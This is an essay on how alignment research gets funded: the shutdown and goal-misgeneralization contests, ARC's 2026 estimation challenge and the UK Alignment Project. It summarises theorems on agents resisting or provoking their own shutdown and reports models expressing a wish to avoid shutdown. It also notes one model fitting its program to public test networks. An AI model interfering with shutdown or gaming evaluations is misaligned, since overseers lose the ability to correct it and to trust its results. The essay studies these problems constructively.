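| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Theorems on why useful agents interfere with shutdown, and a proposed remedy |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions conflict |
| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 | A mathematical framework for how systems acquire unintended goals |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 | Explaining an agent through a series of simpler and simpler circuits |
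| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | Shutdown | $6,000 | Using language models to write tests for language models |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | Giving an agent something to gain from shutting down |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 | Predicting people's preferences from the structure of their values |

Honourable mentions earned $1,000 each. The organisers counted five but listed six, so the total was either $66,000 or $67,000.

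The organisers warned in the announcement that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000, but the short message they suggested readers forward mentioned only the $100,000 maximum. The difference matters to someone like Alice because the final prizes averaged about $520 per entry, which pays for little more than a day of her work, while even a 1% chance of $100,000 would have been worth $1,000.

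Open Philanthropy, the funder, records a grant of $75,000 over a year and a half. It updated the amount in January 2024, after the contests had ended, so the figure doesn't show whether the organisers could have paid a $100,000 prize for an exceptional entry.

### Why useful agents interfere with their shutdown button

Thornley's entry builds on work by Soares and three co-authors, who proved in 2015 that agents often have a reason to interfere with their own shutdown button if they maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes an action might lead to. Thornley proved two theorems that cover a wider class of agents. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024), an updated version of this part of the entry, adds a third theorem, roughly that an agent willing to wait for a larger reward will also give up something now to affect the button later.

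Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that people will press its shutdown button if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to stop them and 90% if it tries to provoke them. If it prefers to keep running, it will try to stop them, because that raises its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. If it prefers to shut down, it will try to provoke them, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. According to Thornley's first theorem, any agent that meets six conditions will act like this. Some of those conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead, are hard to give up in a useful agent.

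One of the six is that the agent has no intrinsic dislike of interfering with the button. A developer could try to train the agent to have one, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that training had penalised, and later discover another. That would be a case of goal misgeneralization, the subject of the other contest.

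An agent that did not care when it shut down would have no reason to interfere with its shutdown. Thornley's second theorem explains why a useful agent usually will care. Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five before either an early or a late shutdown. That gives six possible short runs and six possible long ones, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long.

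If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run, because the long run has improved. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. That allows at most six ties, so the agent prefers one shutdown time to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. If the agent could discover up to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, and the minimum share of pairs with a preference would rise from 83% to 99%. An agent that makes finer distinctions is more useful, but it also has more reasons to interfere with its shutdown.

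Thornley's remedy starts from the idea that someone can lack a preference between two options without the options being tied. For example, someone may have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still have none if the accountant's salary rises by $100. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent can have a gap between every short run and every long run and still prefer five facts to four when comparing two short runs or two long runs. In the example, the number of short-long pairs in which the agent prefers one run to the other falls from at least 30 to zero.

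A developer would train such an agent by putting it in the same situation several times and rewarding it less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues later developed this idea into a specific reward function in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024).

Most real actions change the odds of an early or late shutdown without determining which happens, so the entry also needed rules for gambles. Thornley explains an updated rule in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024). In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that leaves the button alone gets a total utility of 1 if the shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Blocking the button reduces these totals to 0 and 2. Suppose an early shutdown has a 90% chance if the agent leaves the button alone and a 10% chance if it blocks it. Blocking then has the higher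 expected utility, 1.8 against 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser would block. Thornley's agent instead compares the two actions separately for each shutdown time, and it leaves the button alone because that gives one more unit of utility in both cases.

Soares called the entry "a great start", but wanted it shorter and clearer. He also wanted much more about what happens when an agent breaks the standard axioms of rational choice, one of which rules out preferential gaps. Suppose, for example, that the agent has an accountant's job at the higher salary. It has no preference between that job and the clown's job, so it may switch. It also has no preference between the clown's job and the accountant's job at the old salary, so it may switch again and end up $100 worse off than when it began.

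Wentworth, another of the three final judges, argued with David Lorell that preferential gaps lead agents into bad strategies of this kind. Sami Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent could avoid the loss in the example by refusing any job worse than one it had already given up. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a separate worry, that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Thornley had also said that keeping the gaps might be difficult as the agent becomes more capable, and had called the training method speculative. The largest prize therefore went to an idea that one judge had serious doubts about, which is reasonable in a contest meant to reward progress short of a full solution.

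### Two reasonable conditions that conflict

Snyder's entry is easier to check. It concerns two conditions that one might want an agent with a shutdown button to meet. Under the first, "sane pure bets", an agent choosing between two actions with the same chance of shutdown must prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the second, "weak indifference", if one action is better than another both when a shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent must prefer it, whatever its effect on the chance of shutdown. An agent that broke this second condition would sometimes give up utility just to change the odds of shutdown.

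No agent can meet both conditions in every situation without going round in circles. Four actions are enough to show this:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility with shutdown | Utility without shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 11 | 2.9 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so the agent must prefer A, which has the higher expected utility. It must prefer B to C, because B is better by one unit with or without a shutdown. C and D also carry the same chance of shutdown, so it must prefer C, which has the higher expected utility. It must prefer D to A, because D is better with or without a shutdown. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Someone could keep it trading around this cycle indefinitely, charging a small fee for each swap.

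Snyder's original example in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023) has a war, a bet on who will win, and a courier who persuades whichever king he visits to surrender. A commenter suggested a version closer to AI. In it, the agent can look dangerous or safe to the people who might shut it down, and it can either do easily interrupted work or start a long project that pays off only if it keeps running. A then means looking dangerous while doing the interruptible work, and C means looking safe while starting the long project.

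Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore violate one of the conditions somewhere, and the proof helps to find where. Snyder applied it to a design from the 2015 paper by Soares and co-authors. Because that design is indifferent to its shutdown button, it has to accept some terrible bets. For example, it would take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

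The proof also applies to Thornley's proposal. When there are only two possible shutdown times, comparing actions separately for each time means accepting weak indifference, so Thornley's agent has to give up sane pure bets. It can do this by having no preference between A and B, since A is better with a shutdown and B is better without one. This avoids the circle, but the agent may then pass up A, even though A's expected utility is about three times B's.

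Several readers questioned whether the conditions were desirable. One imagined an AI whose task is to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people never want to shut the AI down. If the chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, sane pure bets favours the virus. Another reader thought a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to, not be indifferent. Snyder replied that being able to make an agent indifferent to some event could still help in designing a corrigible one.

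These objections affect how much the result matters but not whether the proof is valid. This helps in a contest without an agreed test, because people who disagree about corrigibility can still agree that four preferences form a circle. Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing other proposals, by asking which condition each one gives up and why, and expressed no reservations.

### Paying for understanding

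Ruthenis's entry won the same amount as Snyder's proof. It concerns how a system comes to pursue something that tends to lead to the goal of its training, rather than the goal itself. For example, evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to love their children. Ruthenis offered mathematics for such cases and suggested a way to formalise how the goals a system has already learned influence the ones it learns next.

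Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but praised it for showing an unusually strong grasp of a part of alignment that people usually understand less well. Under this standard, an author could do well by explaining a weak idea clearly and admitting its weaknesses, much as the old scoring scheme allowed.

The judges also had reservations about several entries that won smaller prizes. De Font-Reaulx noted that people can predict each other's preferences about outcomes nobody has considered before, and suggested they can do this because people value some things for the sake of others. Wentworth found the idea interesting and new, but with little technical development. Ngo described de Sousa's entry as rough but full of ideas that might be promising.

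Nelson proposed that after a shutdown, people should correct the agent's beliefs about its task and perhaps put it back to work. An agent that is unsure of its task might then accept a shutdown to be more successful later. That reason largely disappears once the agent is certain of its task. Ngo thought the scheme would probably also need a way to find out what a powerful model believes, which is close to the ELK problem.

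Paying for understanding makes sense if the sponsor wants to find researchers, and the organisers thought people who reason well about these two problems would be well suited to alignment research. It's a riskier way to choose ideas, because judges can most easily recognise understanding that resembles their own, and may think that someone who rejects their view of the problem has missed the point.

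### Who should judge

Critics had raised this concern about the panel when the contests opened. One commenter found that the four announced judges had only one first-author paper among them at leading machine-learning conferences, by Langosco. The commenter expected the judges to do well, but feared outsiders would conclude that the alignment field had hundreds of thousands of dollars and still could not persuade a single senior machine-learning researcher to take part.

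Sam Bowman agreed. He was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with more measurable criteria. He thought the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. Even if the judging was fair and the contest produced good work, the damage to the field's reputation could cancel out much of the benefit.

The organisers answered that few people had thought seriously about either problem, and that they had chosen judges who had. Soares had led the 2015 paper on corrigibility and had more than 500 citations. They added that several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans and not found them especially strange, and that the contests were mainly for newcomers. The first commenter was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in their own lab would react badly to the panel. The organisers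 invited suggestions for more judges, but the final panel was the announced one without Langosco, so by the critic's measure its members had no such paper.

The organisers' reply is fairly good for a contest aimed at students, which doesn't need famous judges to attract entries. A distinguished researcher who had never thought about shutdown buttons might also have judged Snyder's proof less well than Soares did. But one of the contests' aims was to raise awareness of the two problems, which is harder if other researchers distrust the prize.

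The researcher who thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved said that Soares and Wentworth both believed alignment needs an entire scientific revolution, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals. The researcher also thought a 500-word essay contest screened by students might offend working researchers, but warmed to the format after learning that it was only the first step, and volunteered to judge. The organisers asked for details and promised to consult their advisers, but the researcher is not on the published list of judges.

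This dispute was partly about what counted as progress. The critic listed papers that had designed corrigible agents and in some cases proved them corrigible. The critic also pointed out that the 2015 paper showed only that one approach had failed. Another reader replied that one of these designs appeared to solve a toy problem, leaving open how to train a real system that way. Thornley later judged a related method promising but said it fell short in several respects. Someone who shared the critic's view would probably have rewarded work on forcing companies to use existing methods, but the shutdown contest's prizes went to technical work.

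Ryan Carey, who had won a second prize in the AI Alignment Prize for work on corrigibility, questioned corrigibility as a target in a comment on the winners' announcement. He argued that it isn't quite what a safety guarantee requires, and recommended a different standard that starts with the AI obeying an instruction to shut down.

It is hard to tell from the winners whether the panel's views distorted the results. The two shutdown entries that Soares commented on were formal theory, and they won $27,000 of that contest's $39,000. But both were strong, and Ngo praised other kinds of work. A better test would be to give all 118 entries to judges with a different outlook and see how much their choices overlapped with the panel's.

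### A prize for an established team

Unlike the other winning entries, the one by Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen reported experiments in which language models wrote questions for testing language models. The team produced 154 sets of questions, and people hired to check them agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Larger models more often told users what they wanted to hear and expressed more desire to gain resources and preserve their goals. Training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown.

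Only the last finding directly addresses the contest's question, and a model that expresses a wish to avoid shutdown might never act on it. Still, the rules welcomed attempts to define the shutdown problem more empirically. Ngo thought the paper "gets the ball rolling" on automated tests of important traits, although its specific tests were limited. Thornley's 2024 paper cites this work as evidence that existing models sometimes say they want to avoid shutdown.

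The prize is easy to defend as a reward for useful work. The organisers had encouraged people already working on alignment to enter, and allowed entries that were also planned as conference submissions. But the paper came out in 2022, no more than two months after the contests opened. Producing and checking 154 datasets takes time, so the team had almost certainly begun before anyone announced a prize. The prize is therefore very unlikely to have prompted the work, and the team were not the newcomers the organisers most wanted to reach.

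Perez was also an adviser to the project, so the organisers divided the $6,000 among the other three. Even so, the judges were assessing the work of someone connected with the contest. The outdated rules had promised blind grading, which would have been difficult for a paper the judges might already have read.

The prize may not have deprived a newcomer of anything. The outdated rules guaranteed at least three final prizes in each contest, and the shutdown contest awarded four. The judges gave a finished set of experiments the same $6,000 as de Sousa's rough sketch, which shows how hard it was to compare the entries.

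## Scoring entries by measured error: ARC's 2026 estimation challenge

ARC opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants submit a program that answers a numerical question, and software ranks the programs by the size of their errors and the computation they use. ARC therefore avoids most comparisons like the one the AI Alignment Awards judges faced, between a proof, a set of experiments and a rough sketch. The ranking decides $120,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes. ARC awards the other $30,000 at its own discretion, for ideas that improve its understanding of the problem.

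The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relied on its own judgement in the ELK contest, but it could use a score in 2026 because the new problem had a numerical answer. ARC described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research when it announced the new contest. It also wanted to find out how much language models could contribute to a problem where software can score repeated attempts.

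A score also helps someone like Alice, who might otherwise wait months to learn whether a judge liked her idea. In Phase 1, the first prize round, a team could submit up to 50 programs a day.

### The task

Each program receives the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The program has to predict the average output of every neuron over random inputs. The weights are random too, so the networks have not been trained to do anything.

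In Phase 2, each network has 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h⁽⁰⁾ = X, h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here X is a list of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights of layer l. The score depends on how accurately the program estimates the average of h⁽¹⁶⁾, the output of the final layer. The grader compares the estimates with reference answers, which it gets by running the network on a very large number of inputs, then squares the error for each of the 1,024 neurons and takes the mean.

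An entrant could do the same on a smaller scale. Multiplying by one matrix takes a multiplication and an addition for each of its 2²⁰ weights, or 2²¹ operations. Sixteen layers take about 2²⁵, and the budget for each network is 2⁴¹, so the program can run the network on about 2⁴¹ / 2²⁵ = 2¹⁶, or 65,536, random inputs. If a neuron's output has variance v, the average of N samples has an expected squared error of v/N. The baseline entrants have to beat is plain sampling, which in practice has a mean squared error of about 1,200 billionths in Phase 2, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.001.

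The score also rewards programs that use less of the budget:

score = error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower is better. AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract* describes the 0.1 as a limit on the discount for cheap programs. A sampler that uses half as many inputs doubles its expected error and halves its multiplier, so its score stays about the same. Below a tenth of the budget, the multiplier stops falling and the score gets worse. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

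| Round | Layers × width | Budget in operations | Samples it buys | Prizes for score | Prize for ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 32 × 256 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | About 65,000 | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2 | 16 × 1,024 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,536 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $20,000 |

ARC hoped for "mechanistic" methods, which calculate the averages from the weights without running the network on samples. If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after ReLU is

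μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the answer is 0.399. Calculating it takes a handful of operations, whereas an estimate from 65,536 samples would typically be off by about 0.002.

The formula is exact in the first layer, but ReLU then distorts the distribution, so the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal. The approximation is better in wide networks because each neuron adds up many contributions, and such sums tend to be close to normal. It gets worse with depth because each layer adds a small error that later layers carry forward. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026), from ARC, reports a method that also tracks departures from the normal distribution and beats sampling on wide networks. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, which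 was one reason for holding the contest.

### From average outputs to rare catastrophes

ARC cares about these averages because a probability is also an average. Suppose a developer monitors an AI system with a detector that outputs 1 if the system has done something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a training scheme that uses such a detector. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that raises this average, while another adjusts the AI to lower it.

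If the AI fails on one input in a billion, 65,536 random inputs have less than a 0.01% chance of including a failure. The developer would almost certainly see no failures, just as with a perfectly safe system, and training would have nothing to correct. A mechanistic estimate might reveal the risk without any examples of failure.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the approach ARC hopes to use. Researchers would watch a network during training and record the structure it acquires. They would use this information to improve an estimator, then use the estimator to calculate the approximate chance of a catastrophe on a specified range of inputs. Finally, they would train the network to reduce that estimate.

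The contest covers only the start of this process, because its networks are untrained. Hilton expects following a network as it learns to be much harder. A contest about trained networks would also be harder to design, because entrants could fit a statistical predictor to thousands of similar networks and score well without analysing any of them.

Real systems also receive language and images, whose distribution is much harder to describe than a list of independent normal draws. The scheme seems to need at least a partial answer to ELK too, because a detector that judges an AI's output by appearances may miss the theft of a diamond, just as the owners did.

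The required accuracy is also very different. The best public entries in Phase 2 had a typical error of a little over 0.0001 per neuron, which is excellent for ordinary averages but very large compared with a probability of one in a billion.

### Why sampling won Phase 1

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. But the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). ARC could still be right, since there may be a better mechanistic method that nobody found in six weeks.

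The successful entrants improved on plain random sampling. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every neuron's output. A program can therefore account for input length exactly and sample only directions. Random directions cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced them with a fixed set chosen to cover all directions evenly. This entry scored 155 billionths, 4.2 times better than the 647 billionths of plain sampling.

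*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that several teams independently found the same set of 66,048 directions. One entrant later proved that, for an idealised, very wide network, no fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02% better if every direction has a positive weight in the average. This result shows how to choose test inputs well, which is not the problem ARC most wants to solve.

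Team Puffi entered both mechanistic and sampling programs. Its mechanistic entry scored about 1,650 billionths (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*), about two and a half times worse than plain sampling. According to the census, the team's best sampling entry scored 91 billionths, about 18 times better than its mechanistic one.

Small errors had more chances to accumulate in deeper networks, and the benefit of ARC's more elaborate method fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32. Another entrant found that multiplying the output of a simpler method by 0.992 cut its squared error to about a third. The corrected method did as well as ARC's with one five-hundredth of the computation. Other entrants found nearly the same number, but none derived it from the mathematics of the network. Without such a derivation, ARC has little reason to expect the same correction to work on a trained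 network.

### What the leaders kept to themselves

Most of the best Phase 1 entrants did not publish their methods. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and nearly all of those came without an explanation of the method. The participant attributed this to the prizes, writing that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". An entrant who explains a winning trick before the deadline helps everyone else use it.

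Two entries scored roughly 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, respectively thousands and hundreds of times better than plain sampling. Their errors approached the noise in the organisers' reference answers. Other participants put considerable effort into working out what sort of method could do this. Both entries disappeared from the leaderboard when the organisers recalculated the scores, and the census found no public account of how either had worked. The new leader, whose method was also unpublished, scored 18 billionths, still about five times better than the best published entry.

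Entrants also studied the meter that counted their operations. In Phase 1, they could run code outside the meter, and the grader converted its running time into computation counted against the budget. In one entry, this code took about 0.4% of the running time but made up 12% of the counted computation. Another entrant rearranged the arithmetic and improved their score by 7.5%, with almost no change in accuracy.

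Some participants found mistakes in the meter. For certain large multiplications, it counted the individual multiplications but not the additions, so a program could do about twice as much work for the same count. The participant who reported this had a score of 86 billionths that relied on the mistake, but disclosed that it was invalid and did not select it for the prizes. ARC had warned at the start that entrants could hack the meter, for example by changing its count in memory, and had made them responsible for not doing so.

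Public leaderboards also give people a reason to tune their programs to the networks used for scoring. AIcrowd planned for this by basing the prizes on a final run on fresh networks, where a stored table of answers would be useless. But a faster way of multiplying matrices would work just as well on the fresh networks, so ARC could still pay for an empty success of that kind.

### A wider network and stricter rules

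For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make ARC's style of method more competitive. They also required entrants to do all meaningful calculation through the meter, though programs may spend up to 0.4 seconds per network on uncounted tasks such as running loops. Software checks every submission, and a person reviews any suspicious case that remains unresolved.

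The change of shape had a large effect. In 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a one-person team ranked about tenth in September described a mechanistic program that scored more than 200 times better than plain sampling. The post includes a record of how the program improved:

| Method | Error, in billionths | Share of budget used | Score, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,200 | 100% | 1,200 |
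| ARC's example program, tracking averages and covariances | 3,930 | 2.4%, charged as 10% | 393 |
| Adding the third cumulant | 44.6 | 50% | 22.2 |
| Adding an approximate fourth cumulant | 22.6 | 49% | 11.1 |
| Final version at the time of the post | 21.3 | 25% | 5.4 |

Covariances describe how pairs of neurons vary together. The third cumulant describes how triples of neurons depart from a normal distribution, including how lopsided their outputs are. For 1,024 neurons it has more than a billion entries, and ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo found that the next layer needed only two parts of the cumulant, and rearranged the algebra to calculate them with less computation.

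Part of this success comes from the choice of network. ARC already knew that its methods did well on wide networks and badly on deep ones, so Phase 2 moved toward conditions that suited them. One participant compared a simple mechanistic method with sampling, using equal compute, on networks of many shapes. The two performed about equally at the Phase 1 shape, 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. At a width of 1,024, the mechanistic method stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 layers. Phase 2 produced better versions of the methods ARC wanted, but little evidence that they overcome the weakness on deep networks that ARC hoped others would fix.

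A participant in the forum discussion of the Phase 2 announcement said the winners would be announced on 15 November 2026. The September leaderboard was based on the public test networks, so it is only a rough guide to how the programs would rank on the fresh ones.

### Paying separately for ideas

The table also shows how a score can improve without anyone understanding the problem better. Calculating the full fourth cumulant took too much computation, so 504aldo replaced part of it with the covariance multiplied by one fitted number per layer. This halved the score. 504aldo does not know why it works, and labels the explanation in the code as an unvalidated suggestion from a language model.

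Another participant tested the pattern in a different program and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but had nearly vanished by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different mathematical objects, and corrected an error in the original description. This exchange was possible only because 504aldo had published the method during the contest. 504aldo did so partly because catching the leaders seemed out of reach.

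After that, 504aldo's score improved mostly because the program needed less computation for its arithmetic. Much of the reduction came from a standard way of multiplying large matrices with fewer multiplications, which is unrelated to how neural networks behave. A commenter then noticed 13 exact copies of the program entered from other accounts. Someone else changed one setting in a copy, improved its score by 3.5% and gained 14 places.

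ARC's $10,000 and $20,000 prizes for algorithmic contributions are meant to reward merits that an entry's score doesn't capture. Entrants must submit a written explanation, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas that greatly improve performance. ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation or indecipherable code, though it is open to clever sampling based on an interesting fact about the networks.

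In Phase 1, ARC therefore offered $40,000 in prizes for score, which rewarded the most accurate programs even though most used an approach it cares less about, and a $10,000 prize for the ideas it wanted most. Giving ideas a larger share would have matched ARC's aims better but brought back the judgement calls that a score avoids. ARC could instead require all prize winners to publish their methods after the deadline. This would keep the ranking objective and prevent the best methods from staying secret, though it might deter some entrants.

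The score still makes the judges' job easier than it was in the AI Alignment Awards. ARC plans to start with the explanations of the highest-scoring entries and ask which new idea improved performance most. Entrants can test such a claim by removing the idea and rerunning the program. One Phase 1 participant did this and found that the central component of their design contributed almost nothing but used 61% of the compute.

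### Entries written with language models

ARC encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. For the prizes for ideas, it asks them to say how much of the code and explanation a model wrote and to label any claim they have not checked. If ARC notices doubtful claims stated as fact, it may skip the entry.

Many entrants took up the invitation. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. One participant, who wrote an 82-page report on a Phase 1 entry, had not edited any code by hand. Another listed Claude as a co-author. A contestant can now reach the top ten without writing any code, so the contest is accessible to many more people, but a high score is weaker evidence of the entrant's own skill. A sponsor hoping to recruit researchers this way would need to look at how entrants choose experiments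 and notice mistakes.

One participant also found, after a second model audited the work, that GPT-5.5 had taken a shortcut by fitting a program to the public test networks. Many teams arrived at similar methods, probably in part because they were using similar models, according to the 82-page report. ARC's ELK contest had also drawn many similar entries, probably because its entrants had all read the same report. Language models could make entries similar even when entrants never read each other's work.

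An AI model has also contributed to the theory behind the contest. ARC's research rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that every computation with a random input has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling. ARC had hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always do strictly better, by a margin that grows slowly with the amount of computation. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several kinds of problem, as well as a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved in a collaboration with ARC. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle.

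AI does well on other alignment work that can be clearly scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems in language models, such as deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same benchmarks for up to eight hours each, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks could measure success, and contrasted them with ELK.

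AI systems now prove major theorems, so a sponsor who can state a hard problem precisely enough for a computer to check the answer may get a solution for the cost of running a model, even without a prize. Prize money may then do more good if it pays people to make vague problems like ELK precise and to show that solving the precise version would help.

### Measurements in other contests

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 2022 to 2023, used measurement differently. Entrants had to propose tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and the organisers tested each one on models of increasing size. Reviewers also judged how important and surprising each task was. The sponsors offered up to $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000, but awarded only eleven prizes of $5,000.

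Researchers at Google later tried the eleven winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four, and on six it fell and then recovered. The original measurements were sound, but most of the trends did not continue far beyond the models the organisers had tested. ARC faces a similar risk when it moves from small random networks to large trained ones.

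Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection contest, is closer to ELK in subject. To score a lie detector, someone has to know which statements are lies, so the contest has the same limitation as staging thefts to test a reporter.

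## Selecting grant proposals: the UK's Alignment Project

Grant-makers have to choose among projects that nobody has carried out yet, whereas contest judges have finished work to assess and, in ARC's 2026 contest, a score as well. In the Alignment Project, AISI made its first and largest cut using a form that allowed about 1,200 words on the proposed research.

AISI opened the project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million for the previous year, so the new fund was large for the field. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, had committed far more, £59 million, to its own AI safety programme.

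OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later. By February 2026 total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so some of the money comes from companies that build the AI systems the project aims to align. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company supports the project because of the need for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

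### From more than 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant research.

AISI assessed each form on five questions:

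- **Relevance:** does the project address a well-defined problem within AISI's aims?
- **Feasibility:** are the methods and expected outcomes clear, and realistic for the time and money?
- **Innovation:** does the project go beyond small improvements to existing work?
- **Actionability:** will it produce tangible outputs that someone can use?
- **Team:** do the researchers have the expertise and track record to deliver it?

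Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. They worked on the budget, the plan and the "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research would eventually make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the results. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped write.

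AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful projects came from eight countries.

| Step | Number | Share of previous step | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | 7.5% |

The percentages are based on exactly 800 applications, but the reported total was "over 800", so the true shares are slightly lower. An applicant's odds were a little better than in the AI Alignment Awards, where about 6% of entries won a final prize, and much worse than in the ELK contest, where about 16% of proposals won a prize.

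About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, or nearly 95%, failed at the first stage on the basis of the short form. The independent panel never saw those 700. Research sponsors reviewed them, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The published timetable gave AISI only a week between the deadline and the shortlist. Some forms presumably arrived early, but a reviewer working to that timetable can't have spent long on an unfamiliar idea.

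AISI also gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. That is understandable with 800 forms and a week to read them, but a researcher from another field could not tell whether the idea was bad, the form was unclear or the reviewer had misunderstood. ELK entrants who emailed ARC an outline had a chance to find out.

The round still wasted less work than a contest of the same size might have. If an expression of interest takes three days, the unsuccessful applicants together spent about ten working years on their forms. If 740 people had each done a month of research and then lost a contest, they would have spent more than sixty working years. Some of that research would have been useful anyway, whereas a rejected form mostly just helps the applicant write the next one.

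In the second stage, each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria. This may have helped unusual proposals, because a project that did not interest one funder might have appealed to another. But only proposals that AISI had shortlisted reached this stage.

### A year as the default

The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million averaged £450,000 across 60 projects, though the average cash grant may have been smaller because the support included computing credits. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the partners that joined later may have nearly doubled the size of the round.

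UK AISI's *How to apply* gives the expected length as 6 to 24 months, "with a default of 1 year". For projects that AISI funded directly instead of through its partners, it recommended only 4 to 6 months. This may be because AISI planned to issue grants in November and the British government's financial year ends in March. One applicant pointed out that projects were expected to begin within two weeks of an agreement, which left no time to hire anybody. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timelines and ask for a later start.

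A year is short compared with the programmes that have the best evidence behind them. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years and reviewed them leniently the first time. ARC took more than four years to get from its ELK report to a contest that software can score. Someone who starts a hard theoretical problem from scratch will probably spend much of the first year learning why the obvious ideas fail, as Alice did.

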